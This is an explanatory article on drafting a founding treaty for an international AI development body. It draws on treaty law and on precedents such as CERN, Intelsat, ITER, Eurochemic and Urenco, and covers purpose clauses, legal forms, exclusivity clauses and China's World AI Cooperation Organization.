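# Drafting a founding treaty for an international AI development body

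## What a founding treaty does, and which bodies serve as models

An international AI development body is a proposed organisation through which several states would jointly build and run advanced artificial intelligence. The usual models are the scientific and technical bodies that governments have set up together since the 1950s, such as the particle physics laboratory CERN near Geneva, the satellite operator Intelsat and the fusion project ITER in southern France. Governments created each of these by a founding treaty (or constituent instrument), a written agreement that set out what the body was for, who would direct it and who would pay. Such a treaty normally creates an international organisation, which is legally separate from its members and can own property, hire staff and sign contracts in its own name.

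*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers forty-nine proposals and sorts them into seven models by function. An international AI development body fits the model for joint research. The other six models are for different work, such as assessing the science, coordinating regulation or enforcing limits. The review also separates formal organisations, which rest on a founding document, from informal groupings such as the G7. Heads of government can meet and issue statements without a treaty, but an organisation that has to own data centres and employ engineers must be a legal entity, which states ordinarily create by treaty.

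### From negotiation to a binding treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for making treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title and whether it consists of one document or several. "Convention" and "agreement" therefore carry the same legal weight. The rules also apply to founding treaties, subject to any special rules of the organisation concerned.

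The Vienna rules have two limits here. First, the convention took effect in 1980 and does not apply to earlier treaties, so its rules bear on CERN or Intelsat only where they restate custom, meaning practice that states accept as law. Many of the rules do restate custom. For example, the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a drafting handbook, treats the rule on adopting a text as custom that the convention wrote down. Second, the convention covers treaties between states, but organisations sometimes join treaties too. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is one of ITER's seven parties. In a mixed treaty like this, the Vienna rules still govern the states' dealings with one another. A separate convention of 1986 deals with treaties to which organisations are parties, but it was not yet in force when the handbook appeared. The same issue would arise for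 an AI body with the European Union as a member.

States first negotiate the treaty through delegates, who need "full powers", a document in which their government authorises them to act for it. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can negotiate without one. Once the wording is settled, the states adopt it. All of them must consent, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of those present and voting are enough unless the same majority chooses another rule. For a technical body, much of the work may already be done by this point. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) followed an agreement of February 1952 under which European states had formed a council to plan the laboratory. The parties to the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the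 *Official Journal of the European Union*, had a complete engineering design before they signed.

A definitive signature binds a state with no further step. More often, a state signs subject to ratification. It must then avoid only acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and even this duty ends once the state makes clear that it will not join. Intelsat's permanent treaty of 1971 allowed both kinds of signature. According to the dates in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), Australia, Canada and Indonesia signed definitively on 20 August 1971, the day the treaty opened for signature, whereas France completed its consent only in September 1972.

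Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound, usually after an approval procedure at home. Some states call the same act "acceptance" or "approval". A state that did not sign can accede, which has the same legal effect as ratifying, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. In each case the state delivers a document to the depositary, the treaty's custodian. The depositary is the head of UNESCO for CERN and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency for ITER. For Intelsat it was the United States government. A state may try to attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes some provision for itself. The organisation's competent organ has to accept any reservation to the founding treaty, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

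A state may ratify a treaty months after signing it, or not at all. Britain deposited its ratification of the CERN convention on 30 December 1953, six months after the text opened for signature, as the UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960) records. Britain also signed the 1998 agreement on the International Space Station, but the table of parties in the Dutch government's *Agreement among the Government of Canada, Governments of Member States* shows no British ratification. Some states also need a statute to give a treaty effect in their own law. Canada has one for the Space Station, published by its Department of Justice, with the agreement in its schedule. A state cannot use a gap in its national law to excuse a failure to meet its treaty obligations to the other parties.

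A treaty enters into force when the conditions set in its text are met. If the text sets none, the Vienna Convention requires every negotiating state to consent first. CERN's treaty required the consent of seven states, including Switzerland as host, and those states had to account for at least 75 per cent of contributions. It met these conditions on 29 September 1954, fifteen months after signature. ITER's treaty required the consent of all seven parties. The clauses on signature, ratification and entry into force apply as soon as the states adopt the text, because they are needed to bring the rest of the treaty into force. States that want to start sooner can also agree to apply all or part of the treaty provisionally, before it formally enters into force.

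The organisation normally does not exist in law until its treaty enters into force. The members' representatives then meet as a council, appoint a director and adopt a budget. ITER's depositary had to call the first council session within three months of entry into force, provided that all parties had by then put the organisation's privileges and immunities into effect.

The basic rule is that a treaty gives outside states neither duties nor rights without their consent. They must accept a duty expressly and in writing, but the law presumes that they agree to a right unless they indicate otherwise. A treaty rule can in time bind outsiders as custom, but only if states in general follow and accept it, which the treaty's parties cannot bring about by drafting. So if ten states founded an AI body and promised each other to train their most powerful models only there, an eleventh state could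 go on training its own, but it could not demand a share of the results unless the founders had chosen to offer one.

### The documents beside the founding treaty

Founders usually spread the rules over several documents, partly because different parties have to sign different documents and partly because some rules need changing more often than others. CERN, for example, has a Financial Protocol attached to its convention. The council can amend the protocol by a two-thirds majority, so long as the change does not conflict with the convention, whereas amending the convention takes written acceptance from every member state.

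The **headquarters agreement** is a treaty between the organisation and the state where it has its seat. It covers premises, taxes, staff and the local law that applies on the site. The organisation has to exist before it can conclude this agreement, so the founding treaty can only provide for one. CERN's site crosses the border between Switzerland and France, so its list of legal texts includes a separate agreement with each country, plus joint agreements on radiation protection, the law for contractors who work across the site, and help in emergencies. ITER's treaty calls for a headquarters agreement with France, an agreement on site support, and an agreement with each member that hosts a field team.

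A **protocol on privileges and immunities** extends an organisation's legal protection to the other member states. Immunity shields the organisation, its property or its staff from national courts and enforcement, so that no single member can disrupt the shared work by seizing equipment or prosecuting officials for doing their jobs. CERN's convention left these protections to agreements with each member, and CERN now also has a separate protocol. ITER's drafters put the core protections in the founding treaty itself.

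An **operating agreement** governs money and day-to-day operations, and companies may be able to sign it. For Intelsat, governments concluded the founding treaty, and each then either signed the operating agreement or designated a telecommunications entity, "public or private", to sign instead. These governments and companies, called "Signatories", supplied the capital and held investment shares. Each country's own law determined a company's obligations to its government. An earlier pair of texts, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), used the same division.

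The Space Station partners layered their documents differently. The top layer is the intergovernmental agreement, whose English text is in the Dutch government's *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie* (1998). Memoranda of understanding between NASA and each of its counterparts are subject to that agreement, and more detailed implementing arrangements are subject to the memoranda.

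### Six model bodies

The table lists the bodies a drafter is most likely to borrow from. Each date is when states signed the founding text or when it opened for signature.

| Body | Founding text | First members or signatories | What they set out to build | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Convention, 1 July 1953 | Twelve European states | Particle accelerators and a shared laboratory at Geneva | International organisation |
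| Intelsat | Interim agreement, 20 August 1964; definitive agreement, 20 August 1971 | Open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union; more than sixty states when the definitive agreement took effect in February 1973 | A global system of communications satellites | At first a joint undertaking under a committee, with a US company as manager; from 1973 an international organisation with a separate operating agreement |
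| European Space Agency (ESA) | Convention, 30 May 1975 | Ten Western European states | Scientific and applied satellites, and rockets to launch them | International organisation |
| International Space Station | Intergovernmental agreement, 29 January 1998 | United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European states | A permanently crewed station in low Earth orbit | Partnership without a new organisation; each partner owns the parts it provides |
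| ITER | Agreement, 21 November 2006 | China, Euratom, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States | An experimental fusion reactor | International organisation |
| SKA Observatory | Convention, 12 March 2019 | Australia, China, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, South Africa and the United Kingdom | Two large radio telescope arrays, in Australia and South Africa | International organisation |

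CERN is the purest case of states pooling money for open science. It has lasted, and Slovenia became its 25th member state in June 2025 (CERN, 2025). Anyone who hopes to bring rival powers into an AI body will look first to ITER and the Space Station, because the United States and Russia take part in both, and China also takes part in ITER.

Intelsat is the model most like a business. Its founders wanted satellites in orbit quickly, so in 1964 they put off setting up a permanent organisation. They put a committee in charge, and under it the Communications Satellite Corporation, an American company, did the work. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), written with an AI joint project in mind, singles Intelsat out because the United States could have built such a system alone but gave up some control to make it international. A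 country with a lead in AI would be in a similar position. The paper is a rough research note, however, and relies partly on conversations with language models.

The Space Station partners agreed on a framework for cooperation under American leadership, and each kept jurisdiction over its own modules. Unlike the other models, this one did not create an organisation. ESA also appears in the agreement, as the agency that acts for the European governments and owns what they contribute, which shows that an international organisation can take part in a looser partnership.

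All six bodies were successfully negotiated and established, so they cannot show how often such attempts fail. The Space Station partners needed a second agreement. Their first, from 1988, had by 1992 entered into force only between the United States and Japan, and they wrote a new one after inviting Russia to join. *International AI Institutions* warns that proposals modelled on decades-old organisations may underestimate how far governments now prefer to extend existing rules and institutions, and how far American policy has moved towards non-binding agreements. Of the six, only the SKA Observatory dates from the past fifteen years, and sharing a radio telescope is much less contentious than sharing advanced AI.

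### Where AI departs from the models

The main product of an AI body would be a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run or alter the model on their own computers. A departing member or a thief could therefore take the whole product and leave the original in place, whereas an accelerator or a fusion reactor is hard to move. This changes the effect of clauses borrowed from earlier treaties. CERN must publish its results or make them generally available, and the same duty applied to weights would give the model to everyone, including states that paid nothing. Military use is also harder to exclude. CERN's convention rules out work for military requirements, which restricts a particle physics laboratory very little. ITER's members, whose technology is more sensitive, may use what the project gives them only for peaceful purposes. But a single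 AI model can write a company's software and look for weaknesses in an enemy's, so a drafter could not separate civilian from military uses simply by choosing what to build.

CERN and ITER were set up to build machines that no company was selling, and governments could start from scratch. By contrast, private companies now make most advanced AI, and they already have the model weights, the engineers and much of the computing equipment. A treaty binds the states that join it but does not by itself transfer any of this to them. Intelsat is the nearest precedent, since companies could sign its second agreement and one of them ran the system in the early years. But the US Congress had passed a statute in 1962 to create that company for the purpose. Today's AI developers grew without a treaty and compete with one another, and some could keep operating without one. Member governments would have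 to offer them terms worth accepting, or be ready to compel them under national law.

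## Defining the purpose: what the proposed AI bodies would do

A treaty's purpose clause limits what the organisation may lawfully do, so drafters have to settle it before the clauses on money, votes or property. Unlike a state, which can act on almost any subject, an international organisation has only the powers that its members give it in the treaty, expressly or by implication.

In the leading case, the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, in 1993 whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law. In July 1996 the Court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three. It said the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but those effects are the same whether or not the use is lawful, so the question of legality lay outside the organisation's work. The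 Court accepted that an organisation may have implied powers, which its treaty does not list but which it needs to achieve its objectives. On the same day the Court answered a similar question from the UN General Assembly, which has a much wider remit.

Within a year or two of opening, an AI body could face a dispute over what its treaty allows. Suppose the treaty made its purpose research on the safety of advanced AI, and the director then asked for money to train a frontier model, meaning one as capable as the best that companies have. The director could argue that nobody can study the most dangerous systems without having one. A member that joined in order to slow such systems down could argue that the treaty does not mention building them. Both readings are defensible. A broader clause, such as "promote AI for the benefit of humanity", would avoid the dispute but would also let a majority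 on the council direct the organisation to do almost anything.

### Two older clauses and the problem of dual use

CERN's convention takes the narrow route. Besides banning military work and requiring publication, it confines the laboratory to fundamental research and closely related work.

Article III of the 1971 Intelsat agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series, ranked the organisation's purposes. The "prime objective" was to provide satellite capacity, on a commercial basis, for international public services such as telephone calls, data and television relays, and to offer it to all areas of the world without discrimination. Intelsat could also carry other domestic public services if these did not impair the prime objective. Specialised services, such as radio navigation, weather observation and broadcasting direct to the public, ranked lowest. Intelsat could carry them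 only on request, under contract and with the authorisation of the member governments' assembly, and never for military purposes.

The military bar applied only to specialised services, so nothing in Article III stopped a defence ministry from leasing an ordinary telephone circuit on an Intelsat satellite. The drafters had classified services by type, not by customer, which meant the organisation did not have to find out what customers said over its circuits.

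CERN's ban would not keep a general-purpose AI model out of military use, because it governs only what the laboratory works on. Intelsat's approach would work better, since an AI body could offer every customer the same general service and refuse to adapt a model for targeting or cyberattacks. But a capable general model needs little adaptation, so an army with an ordinary account would already have much of what it wanted. Both approaches also depend on the body running the model on its own computers, where it can set conditions and cut off a user. Once a member holds the weights, the organisation has little means of checking whether that member obeys a ban on military use.

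The duty to publish also needs a limit. The treaty could require the body to publish its safety findings and test results but exempt model weights. Some cases would still be hard, since a paper on how a model's safeguards fail can also help someone defeat them.

### Proposals that share a label

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for bodies with quite different jobs. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe four institutions with different functions. A commission would establish what experts agree on, and a governance organisation would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. Neither would develop AI. The AI Safety Project, which they compare with CERN and ITER, would bring researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models so that they could work on reducing the risks. The Frontier AI Collaborative would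 be a partnership of governments and companies that develops or acquires advanced AI and spreads access to it, mainly for countries that the market serves badly. Its precedents are health bodies such as Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries.

Each of the research and access bodies has a weakness that comes from its purpose. A safety laboratory that builds no frontier models would depend on companies for access to theirs, which Ho and colleagues expected it could struggle to get. They also doubted whether it was worth drawing safety researchers away from those companies. The Collaborative would face the dual-use problem, because distributing a capable system more widely would make more misuse possible.

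Their paper also has a table rating eight functions against four objectives: spreading useful technology, harmonising regulation, ensuring safe development and managing geopolitical risk. Six of the functions get a "yes" for at least one objective. The other two, safety research and building frontier AI, get no more than a "maybe" for any of them, and these are the two functions that most versions of a "CERN for AI" would perform. The ratings are judgements, and several of the people who made them worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which have an interest in who builds frontier AI. Still, they give drafters a reason not to assume that joint development is good in itself, and to state in the treaty what the development is for.

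In Europe, "CERN for AI" often means a publicly funded developer that would give the continent its own models and computing power. The main purpose is independence from foreign suppliers, though supporters also speak of trustworthy AI. That independence is hard to reconcile with CERN's duty to publish, because governments that pay for it will want preferential access to what the developer produces. The founders might set up the developer under European Union law instead of a new treaty.

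The American-led version has a more explicit security purpose. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that the United States and its allies train frontier models jointly with companies in highly secure facilities. Belfield argued that such a project could be safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a large technology company or a single state. Access to advanced chips would be the main reason to join. Belfield expected frontier training to require cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030, more than almost any company could afford. The partnership would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot worked, absorb the remaining projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries.

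That sequence makes the purpose clause hard to draft. A clause written for the pilot would not authorise the organisation to absorb other developers, but if the clause included that power from the start, governments would have to approve the final stage before they had seen the first. Belfield describes the project as non-adversarial, but China would be outside it until the last stage and might well disagree.

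The most ambitious proposals would give one organisation exclusive rights to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful mental work. The philosopher William MacAskill has drafted a treaty for such a body.

*OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (The Express Tribune, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in May 2026 OpenAI backed a much more modest global body, led by the United States with China as a member. It would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. The reported functions do not include training models, so this would be a governance organisation, and companies would continue to build the systems.

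### The World AI Cooperation Organization

One proposal has already led to a signed founding treaty. Li Qiang, China's premier, announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), written shortly before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues compared the plan with fourteen other AI governance bodies and texts. They scored how strongly each one emphasised sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2 and the European Union's AI Act −2. They found no other organisation that was open to any sovereign state, applied no test of values and centred its agenda on development.

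WAICO scored 1 on a separate five-point scale for organisational features such as a charter, a budget and voting rules. For WAICO, Guey and colleagues were reading a founding announcement, while several of the other texts were negotiated law. Announcements tend to be broad, as Guey and colleagues acknowledge, so the contrast in aims may turn out smaller than the scores suggest.

The signing took place in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Wang Yi signed for China, and representatives of 29 countries signed as founding members, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.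 Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July.

By November the Chinese foreign ministry was counting 38 founding members, according to *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), a report on a ministry briefing by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. The numbers add up if the first 29 did not include China. If they did, one signatory is missing from both lists.

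On 6 November 2026, China's legislature approved the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京日报, reprints the official one-sentence decision. China's foreign ministry said the country was the first to ratify. According to *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, an 18 November report by the Russian state broadcaster Вести.ru, Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, then signed an order accepting the agreement and instructing the Russian foreign ministry to notify China.

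It is less clear whether the treaty is in force. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, an article on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November 2026 as the date for the agreement, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's order and may have confused the two. China is the depositary, so a notice from Beijing would settle the matter. On 9 November the Chinese ministry was still speaking of work to set up the organisation. Its statements on the signing and the ratification leave out how many ratifications the treaty needs, who will pay and how members will vote. Клерк.ру reports that Russia's foreign ministry has published the treaty text.

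Descriptions of WAICO's purpose broadly agree. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and global governance so that AI develops beneficially, safely and fairly. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from RCC, a communications body that includes Russia and several of its neighbours, WAICO's main functions include harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Клерк.ру adds technology exchange, coordination of national strategies, and joint scientific and educational projects.

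None of these accounts lists model training. Joint scientific projects come closest, and with implied powers they might cover a modest shared model, perhaps for languages that companies neglect. Implied powers would be much harder to invoke for a frontier training programme, because an organisation can harmonise standards and train engineers without one. If the members wanted WAICO to develop models, it would be safer to amend the treaty or add a protocol.

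Jianyun Huang, a legal researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, proposed a design along those lines a week after the signing, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). Huang would have WAICO set binding safety standards and monitor compliance. Subsidiary bodies would handle particular projects, each under its own protocol and voting rules. Huang's two examples are a consortium to share computing power and a facility to evaluate frontier models. Huang argues for what WAICO should become and does not interpret the signed treaty, but even under this proposal the organisation would test frontier models, not build them.

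Huang would also confine WAICO to civilian AI and leave military uses to other treaties. The signed agreement may do the same. Kazakhstan posted the document for public comment before the ceremony, and Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* describes the organisation's aims as covering AI "exclusively for civilian purposes" (in translation). Some members may not be content with that limit. At a first summit in Beijing, an Iranian official stressed the need to counter military uses of AI, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. If the treaty limits WAICO to civilian AI, a member that wanted it to act on AI weapons would face the same obstacle the WHO faced in 1996.

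### Exclusivity as a drafting choice

Nothing in these accounts suggests that joining WAICO restricts what a member may build at home. A founding treaty could include such a restriction, and whether it should is one of a drafter's larger choices. The options range from members promising nothing, which would make the joint body one more developer, to members promising that no one in their territory will train a frontier model except through the organisation. Intelsat's founders chose an arrangement between these extremes.

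The preamble to the Intelsat agreement set the aim of a "single global commercial telecommunications satellite system", but the operative rules in Article XIV were weaker. A member that planned a separate system for international public services first had to supply the relevant information and consult the Assembly of Parties. The Assembly considered whether the new system was technically compatible with Intelsat's and whether it would do Intelsat significant economic harm. For domestic systems, the Board of Governors considered only technical compatibility. In every case, Intelsat had six months to respond with a recommendation. A member that skipped the consultation was in breach, and the Assembly could treat it as having withdrawn. A member that consulted and went ahead after being told its plan would damage Intelsat was in a much stronger legal position, although a general clause required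 members to further the preamble's principles.

These rules did not preserve a single system. From 1984 the United States, Intelsat's most important member, supported private American satellite companies that wanted to compete with the organization.

Some of Article XIV would carry over to AI. It covered plans by any "person within the jurisdiction" of a member, so a government had to consult about its companies' projects as well as its own. An AI treaty would need similar wording, since companies do most of the training. The test of economic harm would also carry over. The test of technical compatibility would not, because AI models trained in different countries don't interfere with each other the way satellite signals can. Members would therefore need some other reason to cooperate, such as access to the organisation's models or chips. The six-month timetable, which was short for a satellite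 system, would also have to change, because an AI developer can train and release a new model in that time.

Intelsat also exempted systems built "solely for national security purposes". If an AI treaty used the same wording, a model that a company sold to both businesses and the armed forces would still fall under the duty to consult. A secret military model would be exempt, even though it is probably the project other members would most want to know about. Without the exemption, however, the treaty might lose the military powers whose membership makes it valuable.

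An exclusivity clause must also define which models it covers. The usual proposal is a threshold based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In 2024 Belfield described 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard for extra regulatory scrutiny. Training runs of this size need large, expensive data centres, so they are hard to hide. A fixed threshold would quickly become outdated, though. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. On that trend, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only about 10²⁵ in two years, which is below the threshold.

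Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the treaty's purpose. Belfield expected it to rise over time so that it would keep covering only a handful of frontier systems. A rising threshold suits a clause meant to protect the joint body's lead. If the aim is to keep a dangerous capability out of other hands, the threshold has to fall, and it will cover more and more developers as it does. The council will need the power to adjust the threshold, and the purpose clause should state which aim the council is to follow.

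### Does a joint developer distract from binding limits?

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI oppose the whole idea of a "CERN for AI". They think governments lack the will to set binding limits on dangerous systems and the means to enforce them, and that a new laboratory would not fix this because the problem is not a lack of research. Politicians are most likely to fund a developer that tries to catch up with the leading companies, and it would probably stay behind them and do little for safety. Merging the leading companies into one project and pausing work outside it would do far more, but the companies are unlikely to agree. These critics want governments to first negotiate a treaty on what no developer may do, and then create an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections.

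States do not have to choose between developing AI jointly and regulating it. Belfield proposes the allied partnership alongside three other institutions: domestic regulation of frontier AI, an international agency to monitor it, and an agreement that only countries with certified regulation may import advanced chips. Chips are the incentive to join all four. A joint project could also make inspection easier if it concentrated frontier training at a few secure sites. Ho and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that a share in jointly developed AI could persuade states to accept a wider system of rules.

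Nuclear history also only partly supports the order the critics prefer. The IAEA began work in 1957, with promoting nuclear energy as one of its main tasks, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. So an organisation that offered benefits came before the broad treaty limits it now helps to verify.

But Belfield's plan also starts with domestic regulation, and part of that is gone. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the American executive order on reporting large training runs. Diplomats and ministers also have limited time, and a long negotiation over where to put a laboratory could take up much of it. The objection is strongest against a catch-up developer, which would add a competitor without restricting the existing ones. It is much weaker against a treaty with a strict exclusivity clause, because a promise not to train frontier models outside the joint body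 is itself a binding limit, and members would need some form of verification to rely on it.

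## Choosing a legal form

A treaty promise to train frontier models only in a joint body binds states directly and companies only through their governments. The body's legal form determines whether companies can take part directly, who can give it orders and how soon it can start work. Drafters can choose among five broad forms used by existing bodies, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed doing without a new organisation.

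### A full international organisation

CERN and ITER have the standard form, in which the treaty itself creates the organisation and a council of member states controls it. Such an organisation has members instead of shareholders and does not depend on any one country's company law. Hoos and Irgens, board members of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, credit CERN's treaty with giving it political legitimacy, stable funding and independence from industry and from any single government. They also value that each member state sends one scientific and one political delegate to CERN's council.

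Setting up such an organisation takes years, as it did for CERN. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

Secrecy is another difficulty. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that an international laboratory could stop its models from being stolen, because it would hire from many countries and some of its staff might have diplomatic protection. CERN has not had this problem because it publishes its physics. Bostrom adds that governments would have to provide very large sums themselves. Companies that already have frontier models would only be suppliers to the organisation unless the treaty gave them another role.

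### Intelsat's two layers

Intelsat became an international organisation too, but Article II(b) of its 1971 agreement, as published by the United Nations, let a company, instead of the government, be a country's sole signatory to the operating agreement. The 1971 agreement gave governments and signatories separate organs.

Each government had one vote in the Assembly of Parties. The Assembly was formally the principal organ, but it could only offer views and recommendations on general policy and long-term objectives. It had firmer powers over amendments to the founding treaty, specialised services, and relations with states and other organisations. The signatories met separately to decide on changes to the operating agreement and increases in the capital ceiling. A Board of Governors, with seats based on investment shares, managed the business, and the executive staff answered to it. No organ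 could interfere with a power that the treaty gave to another, so a government that disliked a satellite contract could not get the Assembly to cancel it.

The Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), an American company, ran Intelsat's system in the early years. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its origins. In 1961 American officials disagreed over who should own their country's part of the system. The Defense Department preferred private ownership, which it thought would be quicker. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with foreign governments, and the Justice Department worried about monopoly. As a compromise, the 1962 statute created a private company with some state influence. Telecommunications carriers held half the shares and the general public held the rest. Each group had six of the fifteen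 directors, and the President appointed the other three.

COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before the other governments had signed any agreement. As manager, it hired other companies through competitive contracts to develop the technology. COMSAT was also the American signatory, so the largest investor ran the system on behalf of the other members. They accepted this for a limited time because the interim agreement obliged the United States to convene talks on permanent terms, which the Americans expected to be less favorable to them. Under those terms, Intelsat took over management after a transition that lasted until 1979.

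Intelsat's interim form let it move quickly. Its first satellite went up in 1965, and the system had global coverage by 1969. The permanent agreement took four years, from the opening conference in February 1969 to February 1973, but the satellites kept working under the interim rules. An AI body could follow the same sequence, with a leading company in charge of the first phase. Its partners would want the first treaty to require renegotiation, because a country with a working system has little reason to reopen the terms later.

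Intelsat's rule of one signatory per state would be hard to apply to AI. The United States has several frontier developers, so its government would have to pick one, persuade them to form a consortium, or create a new company, as it did with COMSAT in 1962. A developer that managed the joint system would also have its own models to sell, whereas COMSAT had no rival global network. If the treaty left relations between governments and their companies to national law, as Intelsat's did, a government would need a statute or a contract to control how its AI company voted.

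### A company created by treaty

States can also set up a company, with shares and a board, and use a treaty to supervise it. The first large example in the nuclear field was Eurochemic, which twelve governments founded in December 1957 to recover uranium and plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and which Spain joined in 1959. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Projet de loi portant approbation de la Convention relative à la Constitution* (1958) explains that the company's statutes were an annex to the treaty and that the company would come into existence when the treaty took effect. A "Special Group" of the participating governments, within the European Nuclear Energy Agency, exercised the functions that the treaty reserved to governments.

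This form allowed public and private investment in the same enterprise. Belgium, for example, took 44 shares and passed 27 of them to a group of industrial companies, according to a later document of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives. Electricity producers were the main private partners elsewhere.

Eurochemic was slow to build, and owning shares in it did not keep governments from backing rival plants. The plant was expected before 1961, according to the Belgian bill, but it opened in July 1966, and the construction budget rose from $21.4 million to $35.75 million. *Eurochemic*, a history by Belgoprocess, the company that took over the site, says that France and Germany left soon after the opening to develop industrial reprocessing themselves. Together with Belgium they had held more than half the shares. Eurochemic could process at most 60 tonnes of uranium a year, could not compete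 with the large national projects, and stopped reprocessing in 1974. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *EUROCHEMIC 1956-90* (2019) rates it highly as a training ground for specialists but concludes that it was unable to promote a joint industrial policy.

A company that exists only under a treaty can also be at a legal disadvantage. Seidl-Hohenveldern (1987), in *Corporations in and under International Law*, compares such a company to a stateless person. A government can take up a claim against a foreign state on behalf of its own nationals, but if the founders give the company no nationality, no government can do this for it.

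### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, is incorporated under the law of a single country. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each made progress with the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas to concentrate the isotope needed for reactor fuel. Further enrichment by the same process yields material for bombs, so the three governments wanted to sell enriched uranium together without letting the technology spread. Urenco is therefore the closest precedent for an AI body that sells a service and has to protect the technology behind it.

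The three countries drew up a declaration of principles in November 1968, and their ministers agreed on a joint company in March 1969, according to WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. They signed the treaty at Almelo, in the Netherlands, on 4 March 1970, and it entered into force on 19 July 1971. Urenco dates its incorporation as an English private limited company to 31 August 1971. The treaty obliged the governments to promote "joint industrial enterprises" but did not itself create the company. Each government, or a commercial entity it nominated, had the right to an equal interest in these enterprises.

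Urenco's shareholders and board run the business, and the shareholders need not be governments. Its *Annual Report 2022* lists two energy companies, E.ON and RWE, as equal indirect owners of its German holding company. The governments supervise through a Joint Committee, which has one representative from each country and takes every decision unanimously. Under the *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (UK Government, 1971), the committee approves the company's founding documents and the sites of major installations. It decides on security classification, safeguards, and any proposal to transfer or license the technology or export equipment outside the three countries. It can also issue directives on these subjects, which the company must carry out.

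The governments dealt with secrecy first. The Dutch Government's *Interim Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (1970) records that they brought an interim agreement on security and classification into force on the day they signed the main treaty. This let them exchange secret information under common rules for the sixteen months before the main treaty took effect. The main treaty has an annex on security. It bars each government from using the shared information outside the joint work unless the governments agree otherwise, and it lets a government block arbitration of a dispute on security grounds. If a member leaves, the duties on secrecy and non-proliferation continue until the governments agree on new provisions.

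These rules did not prevent one of the most damaging leaks in nuclear history. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor on the centrifuge project, took designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. The treaty bound three governments and, through the committee, their company, but the leak came from an employee further down the supply chain. Pakistan still needed years to build centrifuges, whereas a person who copies model weights needs only suitable computers to run them.

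Article III of the treaty also limited competition from members more strictly than Intelsat's duty to consult. No government could commercially exploit the gas centrifuge, or help anyone else to do so, outside the joint enterprise. A government that wanted to support new commercial research on centrifuges first had to offer the programme to the enterprise, which had four months to accept. If the enterprise declined, the government could go ahead, but it had to offer the results on fair terms before using them. The restriction applied only to commercial use of the centrifuge, so it did not cover military programmes or other enrichment methods. An AI treaty could not restrict a single technique so easily, because developers keep changing how they train models.

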